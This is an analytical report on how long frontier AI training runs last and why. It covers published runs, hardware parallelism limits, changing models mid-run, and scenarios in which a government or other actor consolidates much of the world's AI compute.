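Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model with 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for each token. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2025) reports that pretraining on more than 20 trillion tokens took under 30 days on tens of thousands of chips. The cluster was available 98.48% of the time without anyone having to fix a fault by hand. The team started from a half-size model it had already trained, and the 30 days may not include that training.

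Arcee AI, a small American company, trained Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Arcee says the run took 33 days, according to The Decoder. Sirovatka (2026) rounds this to a month in the conference slides *Trinity Large & torchtitan*.

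The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on up to 1,024 H100s. Pretraining took about 47 days, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

Assuming 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, LongCat-Flash took about 3.2×10^24 FLOP to train, Trinity Large 1.3×10^24 and Olmo 3 1.1×10^24. Grok 3 used at least a hundred times as much as any of them, so these three runs can't show whether the largest runs have become longer. They are also a biased sample, because a developer that trains quickly has more reason to advertise it, and Meituan and Arcee both present their short runs as an achievement.

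### Pretraining and the stages after it

Most published run lengths cover only pretraining, or don't make clear what they cover. Ettinger and colleagues, by contrast, report that Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model.

| Stage | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining, first part | 512 | 9.5 |
| Main pretraining, second part | 1,024 | 35 |
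| Further training on selected data | two runs on 512 each | 1.5 |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | 1 |
| Post-training, including about 5 days of reinforcement learning | varied | 9 |
| Further reinforcement learning, after the first release | 224 | 21 |

Ettinger and colleagues measured 1,960 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, the main pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens would have needed only four fifths of the chip time it used. Crashes and other engineering problems therefore accounted for roughly nine of the 44.5 days.

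Post-training was short but involved a lot of waiting and repetition. The developers tried several learning rates at each stage and evaluated the results before going on, because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work. A sweep of learning rates for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 18 hours of computing but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. The developers lost at least another day during reinforcement learning.

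After releasing the model, the developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run for 21 more days, which produced the stronger Olmo 3.1 Think. This added nearly half as much calendar time as pretraining had taken, but only about 11% as much chip time. The institute may have needed its other chips elsewhere, so the small number used here doesn't show that this stage had reached a parallelism ceiling. The stages of Olmo 3.1 Think add up to 77 days, and pretraining accounts for 61% of them, so the length of pretraining can seriously understate how long a developer waits for its final model.

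Even the 77 days leave out most of the research. The developers worked out their methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied them to the larger one. Ettinger and colleagues warn that substantial changes or new ideas could have made the schedule much longer.

### The number of chips explains much of the variation

Runs of similar size have differed greatly in length. The table shows language models trained with 2.5×10^24 to 5×10^24 FLOP. The figure for LongCat-Flash comes from the calculation above, and the others come from Epoch AI's table.

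| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | February 2024 | 3.9×10^24 | 21 |
| LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | 3.2×10^24 | under 30 |
| Amazon Titan | September 2023 | 4.8×10^24 | 48 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 64 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7×10^24 | 133 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8×10^24 | 180 |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 and LongCat-Flash came out within two months of each other, but EXAONE took more than four times as long to train, with slightly less compute. Its training averaged 2.3×10^17 FLOP per second, which about 600 H100s can deliver at 40% utilization. Falcon-180B trained at nearly the same average speed. The longest language-model runs thus seem to come from developers with few chips, the opposite situation from that of a developer with more chips than one run can use.

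Money and access to chips also limited Arcee. Its run cost about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital the company had raised, according to The Decoder. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, described the project to VentureBeat as "engineering through constraint". Sirovatka and colleagues say they prioritized stable training in the design because they had little time and compute. They used 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens available in their data mix.

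A developer in this position chooses how much to train with the chips it can get, rather than comparing start dates to choose a length as the developer in the deadline model does.

### A test of the deadline model

In spring 2023, students working with Epoch AI researchers compared the deadline model with past runs. They started with 746 runs and dropped all but 95, usually because the length was unknown. The longest of the 95 had lasted six months. That was shorter than every limit the model then gave except the strictest, which was 5.4 months and assumed that hardware, algorithms and budgets all improve.

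The students also tested the reasoning behind the limits. If developers give up training time to get better chips, then among runs from the same year, the longer ones should use chips that deliver less compute per dollar. The students found no such pattern in any year except 2016, for which they had only four runs. On average, developers used chips that were 2.5 years old and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best available. The results changed little when the students looked only at runs longer than 100 hours, or larger than 10^20 FLOP.

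The students also found that longer runs got far more total compute per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer. This part of the evidence is weak because they calculated compute per dollar by multiplying the length of the run by the chip's performance per dollar. The lengths differed by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

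The students concluded with over 95% confidence that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths. The finding about old chips supports their conclusion, but the version of the model for a fixed stock of chips would also predict old chips, and the test could not measure whether anyone waited for better algorithms.

Most of the 95 runs were also tiny by present standards. Grok 3's training run used about 3.5 million times as much compute as a run of 10^20 FLOP, the threshold for the large group. The records are consistent with an upper limit of nine months or a year, but also with many other explanations of why nobody trains for longer.

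### Reasons that developers give

The students also asked developers directly. Many didn't reply, and many of those who did could not discuss the matter. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for anyone to plan run lengths around it. Large jumps between chip generations make prediction especially hard.

New chips can also work poorly at first, which the deadline model leaves out. Arcee's run was among the first large ones on B300s, and its cluster had recurring faults that gradually went away as new firmware arrived. Early versions of the training software did not fully support the chips, and later versions ran more slowly, so the developers had to search for one that worked well. A developer who waits for a new generation may therefore lose part of the expected gain in the first months.

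As Jaime Sevilla, the deadline model's lead author, understands it, developers mostly compare how much a model is still improving with how much attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later. He still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

His description can be turned into a rough calculation, which is new here and not one of his. Suppose a developer starts now with a fixed cluster and wants its model to be as far ahead of its rivals as possible on release. After training for L years, its compute is growing at a relative rate of 1/L a year. If rivals' training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the effective compute of the best competing models grows 15-fold. The developer should stop when its own compute no longer grows faster than that:

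L = 1 ÷ ln 15 = 0.37 years, or 4.4 months.

With algorithms improving sixfold, the answer is 3.5 months. Both figures are much closer to the observed three months than the nine-month limit is. This doesn't prove that developers think this way, since they may also stop when the planned data runs out or when they need the cluster for the next model. But competition can explain short runs without any technical limit. An actor with no close rivals would lose less by releasing late, so the three-month runs of today's companies are a poor guide to how long its runs would last.

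### No known run has been long because of a parallelism ceiling

The published runs are far from the point where extra chips would stop helping. Trinity Large used batches of 101 million tokens for the first 4.9 trillion tokens and 134 million after that, which works out to about 139,000 steps over 33 days, or about 20 seconds per step. Olmo 3 used batches of about 8 million tokens, and each step took just under six seconds.

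Llama 3.1's compute and size imply that it was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its batches reached 16 million tokens, and its steps took seven or eight seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the minimum time for a step at 3.6 milliseconds for a model with 100 layers, which must run one after another. The steps in all three runs lasted more than a thousand times as long.

The utilization cliff is a stricter test. Grok 3's training run took 90 days, but by the square law, a run of that size could finish in about 12 days on 340,000 H100s at peak speed without serious losses. For a run of 3×10^27 FLOP, the minimum is still only about five weeks. If a developer has recently trained a model of that size for six months or more, a shortage of chips or a wish for more compute is a likelier reason than the ceiling.

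## Case reports: changing hardware and methods in the middle of a run

The case against long runs is weaker if developers can adopt better chips and methods during a run as they become available. How much weaker depends on what they can change in a partly trained model, and on how the changed model compares with one trained from scratch.

### What developers can change

During a run, developers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the optimizer's state. For AdamW, that state is running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, which set the size of the weight's next change. None of these numbers depend on the kind of chip, so, as Sevilla and colleagues point out, a developer can stop the run and resume from a checkpoint on new hardware. Adding chips during a run takes engineering effort, according to Epoch AI, but the developers of Olmo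 3 did it on a small scale.

Mixing old and new chips is harder, because in ordinary training every chip has to wait for the slowest one at each step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips train separate copies of the model and combine their results from time to time without waiting for every group. In one experiment, four groups used one type of Google's TPU chips and four used another. The slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18%, but the model was as good as one trained with a method that waits for every group. The model had only 2 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens, so the result is weak evidence about frontier runs.

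The learning rate, the batch size and the mix of training data are easy to change, because they only determine what happens in the next step. The architecture is much harder to change, because the number and width of the layers determine how many weights there are, and the old weights may not be usable in a different design. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is also hard to change, because the model has learned a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary.

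A developer with a fixed stock of chips can benefit only from new algorithms, so its gains depend mainly on how many it can adopt during a run.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a run that changed constantly. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. It trained for only about 180 of those 296 days because the team repeatedly restarted it or went back to an earlier version.

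About every two weeks, the team changed the model or the game and transferred the weights to the new version, a process they called surgery. Some changes improved the training method, while others added parts of the game that the model had not yet played with. The game's publisher also released new versions, and the team switched to the last of them eight days before a match against the world champions. The biggest change to the model came in August 2018, when the team doubled the size of the model's main layer, increasing the parameter count from 44 million to 157 million.

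Each surgery was meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged at first. When the team added units to an ordinary layer, they gave each new unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so the new units had no effect on the rest of the network until training changed those outgoing weights. This didn't work for the main layer, whose units feed back into themselves, so the team used random weights small enough not to lower the model's skill noticeably.

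After a surgery, the team also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust. They introduced new game actions gradually, raising the share of practice games that allowed them from zero to 100%. Once, when they enabled a new action in every game immediately, the model used it badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes. The team mostly could not remove parts of the model without changing its behaviour, so they left obsolete inputs in place and set them to constant values.

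The hardware also grew. Early on, OpenAI reported using 256 GPUs, but at its peak the run used 1,536 just to update the weights.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Afterwards the team trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch with the final architecture and game version.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
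| Calendar time | 296 days | 55 days |
| Compute for updating the weights | 7.1×10^22 FLOP | 1.3×10^22 FLOP |
| Surgeries | more than 20 | none |
| Result | beat the world champions | won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

(The compute figures leave out the practice games. Updating the weights accounted for only about 30% of the cost.)

While the team was still working out its methods, continuing was faster than restarting. Berner and colleagues estimate that a fresh two-month run after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Continuing also meant that the team always had a skilled model for testing features that matter only at a high level of play.

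Once the methods had settled, training from scratch worked better. Rerun needed less than a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and became the stronger player. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level, while Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it. Surgery preserved the model's skill from one version to the next, but it seems to have limited how good the model could get.

A simple calculation shows when a restart pays off. Suppose a new method makes training k times as efficient, and the old run can't adopt it. With the same further compute, a fresh run overtakes the old one once that further compute reaches

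compute already spent ÷ (k − 1).

The fresh run needs half as much compute as the old run has already used if the new method is three times as efficient, and twice as much if it is 1.5 times as efficient.

Rerun's saving would correspond to a k of at least 5.5, but that figure doesn't measure algorithmic progress. OpenAI Five spent much of its compute on old versions of the game and on experiments with training settings, and Rerun benefited from what the team had learned from them. The comparison also rests on a single pair of runs with a small model. Language model developers are forced to make fewer changes, because the task of predicting text stays the same.

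Rerun was quick partly because it used large batches. In tests of early training, its batch size made learning about 2.5 times as fast as a batch size one-eighth as large, and Berner and colleagues would have expected training with the smaller batches to take at least five months. A developer already using as many chips as can help can't speed up a restart this way, so it has more reason to continue its existing run.

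### Growing a language model

Newer experiments test whether a language model can keep what it has learned when researchers enlarge it. The answer depends on whether the comparison counts the compute used to train the smaller model. Leaving that compute out makes sense if the smaller model already exists, but someone planning a whole run from the beginning has to include it.

In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a sparse model whose weights are divided into groups called experts. They took checkpoints at different points in training, doubled the number of layers in each, and trained each larger model with the same amount of additional compute. The model grown from the earliest checkpoint reached an average test score of 42.1%, and the one grown from the latest reached 48.5%. A model of the larger size trained from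 scratch with that same amount of compute reached 38.8%.

Most of this advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues held total compute constant. The grown models were then about as good as the one trained from scratch, or slightly better, except for those grown very late, which were worse. Wang and colleagues recommend spending at least roughly as much compute after growing the model as before.

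A larger run used the same method. A 17-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, was grown to 35 billion parameters for another 300 billion tokens, and was then grown to 70 billion for the last 100 billion. The final model scored 64.2%, which was 6.2 points higher than a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute, and 3 points higher than the 17-billion-parameter model when it kept training to the same total compute. So a developer who already has a well-trained small model and time to spare does better by growing it than by continuing to train it at its old size.

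Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, reports a much bigger saving, counting total compute. He trained models with one layer or none for 80% of the steps, then added all the remaining layers at once. A 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters trained this way used about 80% less compute than one that had all its layers from the start, and its final loss was within 0.2% of that model's. To check that the early training had helped, he also trained a full-size model from scratch for only the last 20% of the steps, which did much worse.

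Growth at 80% of the steps comes very early in the run when measured by compute, because the tiny model's steps use only about a tenth of the total. Bu's result therefore fits with Wang and colleagues' advice to leave plenty of compute for after the growth. The tiny model's steps also run through far fewer layers in sequence, so if the method worked at frontier scale, it would cut the minimum time for the whole run almost fivefold without changing the number of steps.

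One researcher's experiments are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Bu notes that earlier work on language models reported speed-ups of only 1.4 to 2 times. His method also works well only if the learning rate stays constant until the larger model has caught up, which took about 30,000 steps in one set of runs. The developer also plans the growth in advance, whereas someone hoping to benefit from progress during a run has to incorporate ideas that nobody had when it began.

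### Whether the advantage lasts

The benefit of reusing a model tends to fade as training continues. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, widened the layers of small models to produce models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gains. Beyond a certain growth factor, a model trained from scratch learned at least as fast as a widened one, even though the comparison did not count the old model's training. The gains were largest in runs with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter and shrank in longer ones.

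They also found that a grown model doesn't have to start out behaving like the old one. Multiplying the old weights by 0.4 and adding random noise throughout worked better than a standard method that preserves the model's output. OpenAI's team had tried hard to preserve behaviour, which may partly explain why OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the fading in over 450 runs with small models. They trained each model on D1 tokens, then either enlarged it or switched it to computer code or mathematics, and trained it on another D2 tokens. The final loss followed

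loss = E + A × D1^(−a) × D2^(−b + c × log D1),

where the other letters are positive constants. More training beforehand gives the second stage a better start, but it also brings the exponent on D2 closer to zero, so each further token helps less. The effect was stronger for growth than for new data. This is bad news for someone who wants to modify a frontier model late in its run, since by then it has trained on trillions of tokens.

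Converting a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts shows the same pattern. The developer copies the weights of each layer's main block several times to form the experts and adds a router to choose the experts for each token. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that loss fell much more slowly with additional tokens in converted models, with an exponent below 0.085, than in models trained from scratch, where the exponent was 0.161.

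The researchers also calculated when the dense model's training stops being worthwhile. For a dense model with 1 billion parameters that is converted to have eight experts per layer, the break-even point is only 4 billion tokens before the conversion and 4 billion after it. A mixture of experts trained from scratch does just as well with 4 billion tokens in total. For larger models, the break-even point comes even sooner.

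Earlier studies disagreed about how long converting a dense model into a mixture of experts keeps its advantage. According to Liew and colleagues, one found that conversion still saved compute when the further training was as long as the dense training, while another found that a model trained from scratch had already caught up by then. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to model size and the amount of earlier training. They conclude that conversion can help when a dense model already exists and the budget for further training is small, but that someone without a dense model should train the mixture of experts directly.

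Continuing a run with different data can be worse than starting again, even if the architecture stays the same. In *ATLAS* (2025), models that continued from a checkpoint trained on many languages were at first better at a chosen language than models trained on it from scratch, but the fresh models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Switching from many languages to one is a drastic change, and a developer who only improves the mix of web text midway probably loses much less.

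### Cases from large developers

The largest model in these growth and conversion experiments had 70 billion parameters. LongCat-Flash, with 560 billion, also grew from a half-size model, so growth can work at that size. But without a run from scratch for comparison, we can't tell how much compute the method saved.

The other cases come from second-hand accounts. Wang and colleagues name LLaMA Pro, Solar 10.7B and FLM-101B as models that developers grew from smaller ones, but say that the accounts of these models contain little technical analysis. Liew and colleagues cite two teams that converted dense models into large mixtures of experts. Nvidia's training software also supports such conversions, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). These cases are weak evidence that growth and conversion are worthwhile, because developers may use them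 simply to get a larger model quickly from one they already have. Mallik and colleagues say that developers have rarely used growth in large-scale training, but outsiders know little about how companies train their largest closed models.

For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, architecture changes therefore seem worth adopting mainly in the first half of a run, when at least as much compute remains as has been used. The earlier calculation assumed that a developer could adopt half of all algorithmic progress mid-run, which raised the best length from 11 to 15 months. That assumption is probably optimistic if most progress comes from new architectures. It is more plausible if most comes from better data, learning rates and software, which a developer can change much later in a run.

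## Calculations for consolidated compute: how soon it could yield a stronger model

An actor that suddenly controls a very large stock of chips has only rough estimates of hardware limits and algorithmic progress to use in choosing a run length, but they are good enough to compare its main options. Epoch AI has published a calculation for one such actor, a US national project.

### A national project in the United States

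Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked how large a run the US government could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as much of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share, 0.8%, is about $244 billion a year. With three years of such spending, they calculate

compute = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 4.4×10^10 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 = 1.2×10^29 FLOP.

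The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the 1.3 is the yearly improvement in price-performance. An H100 delivers 2.2×10^10 FLOP per second per dollar with 16-bit numbers. Berg and Ho double this figure because they assume training with 8-bit numbers. The run lasts 100 days at 40% utilization. By this arithmetic, the money buys as much computing power as 17 million H100s.

Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that the project gets most of those chips. That gives 27 million H100-equivalents (the combined peak speed of 27 million H100s). They estimate that a 100-day run on these chips would use about 3×10^29 FLOP. The assumptions in the formula above give 1.9×10^29 FLOP, which is closer to their headline figure of 2×10^29.

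They take the 100 days as given, without comparing other lengths or checking whether one run could use so many chips. They do warn that a large scale-up first needs "derisking runs", which take time. They think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

They conclude that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. American utilities already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

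The 7.4 GW estimate is probably too low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives over 10 GW for 15 million H100 equivalents, which would be at least 18 GW for 27 million. Berg and Ho seem to have multiplied the power by the 40% utilization. Without that step, their figure would be 18.5 GW, even after allowing for newer chips that need less power for the same speed. Chips waiting for data still draw a lot of power, so the higher figure is safer for planning.

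### The project's run against the hardware limits

The following comparison is new arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the utilization cliff for a three-month run on H100s at 2×10^28 FLOP, and the cliff rises with the square of the run's length. For 100 days it is

2×10^28 × (100/90)² = 2.5×10^28 FLOP.

The project's run of 1.2×10^29 FLOP is 4.9 times as large. To avoid serious losses, it would have to last √4.9 times as long, or 220 days. It would then use less than half of the project's chips.

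Using all the chips without loss takes even longer, about 490 days, or 16 months. The compute from a fixed stock of chips grows only in proportion to the length of the run, while the cliff rises faster, so the cliff catches up when the run is 4.9 times as long.

These results change a great deal with the assumptions behind the cliff.

| Basis for the cliff | Cliff for 100 days (FLOP) | Project's run, relative to the cliff | Length at which all chips work without loss |
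|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2.5×10^28 | 4.9 | 16 months |
| The same, with a sparse model | 8.6×10^28 | 1.4 | 4.6 months |
| The same, with 8-bit numbers throughout | 9.9×10^28 | 1.2 | 4 months |
| Fast network between all chips | 4.9×10^29 | 0.24 | under a month |

The 8-bit row matters because the first row compares figures that assume different precisions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, while Berg and Ho assume 8-bit training. Halving the size of every number doubles both the chip's arithmetic speed and how many numbers it can move per second, which raises the cliff fourfold in the formula. Developers usually keep some numbers at higher precision, so the real gain would be smaller.

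With a fast network between all the chips, the limit would not affect a 100-day run. The project would also spend most of its money on chips newer than the H100, many of which come in racks whose fast networks connect more chips.

Even in the least favourable row, where utilization falls with the cube root of the number of chips, a 100-day run on all the chips would perform 8.8×10^28 FLOP. That is 27% less than Berg and Ho calculate, a smaller loss than the word "cliff" implies. Extending the run to about 130 days would make up the difference. It would still finish much sooner than the seven-month run, but it would use more than twice as many chips.

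### How much AI compute exists now

The world now has more chips than Berg and Ho's project would have gathered by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

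The six-month figure implies that about 12 million had been sold by mid-2025. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the peak compute of all chips sold then grew 2.6-fold in a year. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates that year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying gives about 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, most of which should be running by now. (A lower figure sometimes appears because it counts physical chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch AI for about 20 million of those.)

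A third of the world's compute is about 10 million H100-equivalents. Google and Meta together owned about that share at the end of 2025, while OpenAI used only 1.7 million, or roughly a tenth of the chips then running. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, so a government could reach a third by taking over the chips of two or three companies. Holding all of the world's compute is more of an upper bound than a realistic case, because no single government could seize it all. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

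The next table repeats the calculation for both actors, assuming, as Berg and Ho do, 40% utilization in 8-bit numbers. The last row uses the earlier rough guess of 10^29 FLOP for a three-month run on current racks.

| | A third of the world's compute | All of it |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 10.3 million | 31 million |
| Compute in 100 days without losses (FLOP) | 7.1×10^28 | 2.1×10^29 |
| Relative to the H100 cliff | 2.9 | 8.7 |
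| Shortest run of that size without loss | 170 days | 295 days |
| Length at which all chips work without loss, H100 servers | 9.6 months | 29 months |
| The same, current racks | 1.9 months | 5.8 months |

The true values probably lie between the last two rows. Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, sold in 72-chip racks and other forms, made up about half of the world's peak compute by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The rest is a mix of older Nvidia chips and chips from Google, Amazon and others, which no developer is known to have combined in one run of this size.

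The stock of compute is also growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the total would reach nearly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and about 120 million a year later. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of a scenario about AI development in 2027, projected 100 million for the end of that year. An actor that took a third of the mid-2026 stock and bought nothing more would hold less than a tenth of the total by the end of 2027, which is a serious drawback for a long run if the actor has rivals.

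### The calendar from chips to a usable model

Building such a stock from nothing takes years. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and deployment, because the lab has to wait for data centres, then power plants and finally chip factories.

| What the developer has to wait for | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
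| A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Consolidation avoids most of this waiting because the chips are already installed and powered, but they are spread across many sites. At The Decoder's ratio, 10 million H100-equivalents need about 7 GW, while the campus that the developer Crusoe is building in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began. The actor would have to connect many sites for one run or move the chips to new sites.

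No one has published an estimate of how long it would take to connect millions of existing chips. The closest precedent is xAI's Colossus data centre, completed in 122 days with over 100,000 H100s. That was exceptionally fast for a new building, but it involved a hundredth as many chips. CoreWeave needed about three months to put delivered chips into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Four months seems a reasonable middle guess for connecting existing sites. Building a single new site instead would likely take a year and a half or more, even with emergency powers.

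Slow links between sites would add losses that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cliff doesn't include. Exchanging gradients less often would reduce these losses, but there is little evidence for such methods at large scale.

The developers can test methods on small models while engineers connect the sites, because such tests use few chips. But small tests may miss problems that appear only in much larger runs. We found no good published figure for how long this testing takes. In the middle case below, it fits within the four months needed to connect the sites, which is plausible if the actor inherits an experienced team and a design that already works.

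Olmo 3's later training took about a month in all. A frontier model needs much more later training, and its developers have to inspect the results between attempts, so the middle case adds two months.

| Stage | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking and power | 2 months | 4 months | 18 months |
| Further tests before the run | none | none | 3 months |
| Main run | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
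| Later training | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| Total | 6 months | 9 months | 27 months |

In the middle case, the main run takes three months, a third of the total wait for the model. Cutting it to one month would shorten that wait by less than a quarter.

### Four ways to use the chips

Suppose an actor gains control at the start of January 2027 and follows the middle calendar, so that its first run can begin in May. It can then choose among four plans:

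- A one-month run on all the chips, despite poor utilization.
- A twelve-month run on all the chips.
- A three-month run followed by a nine-month run, both on all the chips.
- A three-month run on only as many chips as it can use without loss, with the others free for different work.

The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that each run keeps the methods it starts with. It uses the H100 cliff and the cube-root rule for losses above that cliff. Effective compute is measured in FLOP at the efficiency of the methods available in May 2027.

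For comparison, if the compute of the largest ordinary runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise from about 3×10^27 FLOP in November 2026 to around 7×10^27 by May 2027. A model counts as stronger here if it has more effective compute than that.

| Plan | First stronger model ready | Effective compute with a third of the world's chips | With all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | August 2027 | 1.4×10^28 | 3.3×10^28 |
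| Twelve months | July 2028 | 2.6×10^29 | 6.5×10^29 |
| Three months, then nine | October 2027 | 5.1×10^28, then 2.5×10^29 | 1.2×10^29, then 6.0×10^29 |
| Three months, with chips to spare | October 2027 | 2.0×10^28 | 2.0×10^28 |

The one-month run produces a model soonest, but only two months before the three-month run, and with about a quarter of that run's compute. It uses less compute mainly because it is so short. Poor utilization is a smaller factor, since the actor with a third of the chips still gets 64% of what those chips could do in a month, and the actor with all of them gets 51%. Such a run makes sense mainly as a rehearsal, or for an actor that expects to lose its chips.

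The twelve-month run has the most effective compute, but the actor gets no new model for a year and a half. It also depends entirely on a design that nobody has tested near that scale. According to Epoch AI, developers scale up in stages partly because they want to know how well a method works with more compute before they commit to a much larger run.

If an actor splits the year into a three-month run followed by a nine-month run, the second run ends when a single twelve-month run would, with 97% as much effective compute for the actor with a third of the chips and 93% for the actor with all of them. The loss is small because the nine-month run starts with methods that are 1.3 times as efficient, and because nine and twelve months are both close to the best length for a fixed stock of chips, about 11 months. The actor also gets its first model nine months earlier and learns what goes wrong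 at large scale before the main run.

The advantage of successive runs depends on making the last one long. With a third of the chips, the last of four three-month runs would have an effective compute of 1.2×10^29 FLOP, less than half that of the nine-month run.

If the actor has a third of the world's compute, the smaller run needs only 31% of the chips but gives up a factor of 2.5 in compute. If the actor has all of the world's compute, the smaller run needs only 10% of the chips but gives up a factor of 6. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would take about 10 months to make up the first loss and 20 months to make up the second, so the actor needs a quite valuable use for the spare chips to justify the smaller run.

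Spare chips might still be useful for experiments. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once, so an actor with 7 million to spare could carry out hundreds. The results would come too late for the run already under way but could improve the next one. The spare chips could also keep existing services going. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people, and an actor that put all of the world's chips into one run would have to switch those services off.

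Dean expects a leading company in 2027 to use only about 20% of its compute for training runs, compared with 35% for research experiments and 20% for generating training data. An actor that divided a third of the world's compute this way would have about 2 million H100-equivalents for training. It could use all of them in a three-month run without loss, so the ceiling wouldn't affect it.

On current racks, where the three-month cliff is about 10^29 FLOP, the plans that use all the chips keep the same ranking, and their effective compute rises by at most about 40%. The smaller run changes more, since an actor with a third of the world's chips could use them all for three months without loss, leaving none to spare. An actor with all the world's chips would have about half left over.

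### How much stronger the model would be

Little published evidence shows how much a tenfold increase in compute improves a frontier model. The most direct estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which analysed scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the analysis found that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would put American developers about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones. That implies a lead of about 11 months for a tenfold advantage. The 13-month figure needs checking because it comes second-hand from a commentary site and rests on a comparison of two countries.

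If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as in earlier sections, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold increase is worth about 10 months of progress. With the sixfold algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, it is worth about 8 months. Both figures are reasonably close to the 11 months.

The next table uses 11 months. Progress elsewhere continues while the actor trains, so the lead is the gain from extra compute minus the length of the run. If the actor holds all the chips, the lead is measured against the progress that would otherwise have happened.

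| Plan | Gain with a third of the chips | Lead at the end of the run | Gain with all of them | Lead at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3 months | 2 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| Three months on all chips | 9 months | 6 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| Twelve months | 17 months | 5 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| Three months, with chips to spare | 5 months | 2 months | 5 months | 2 months |

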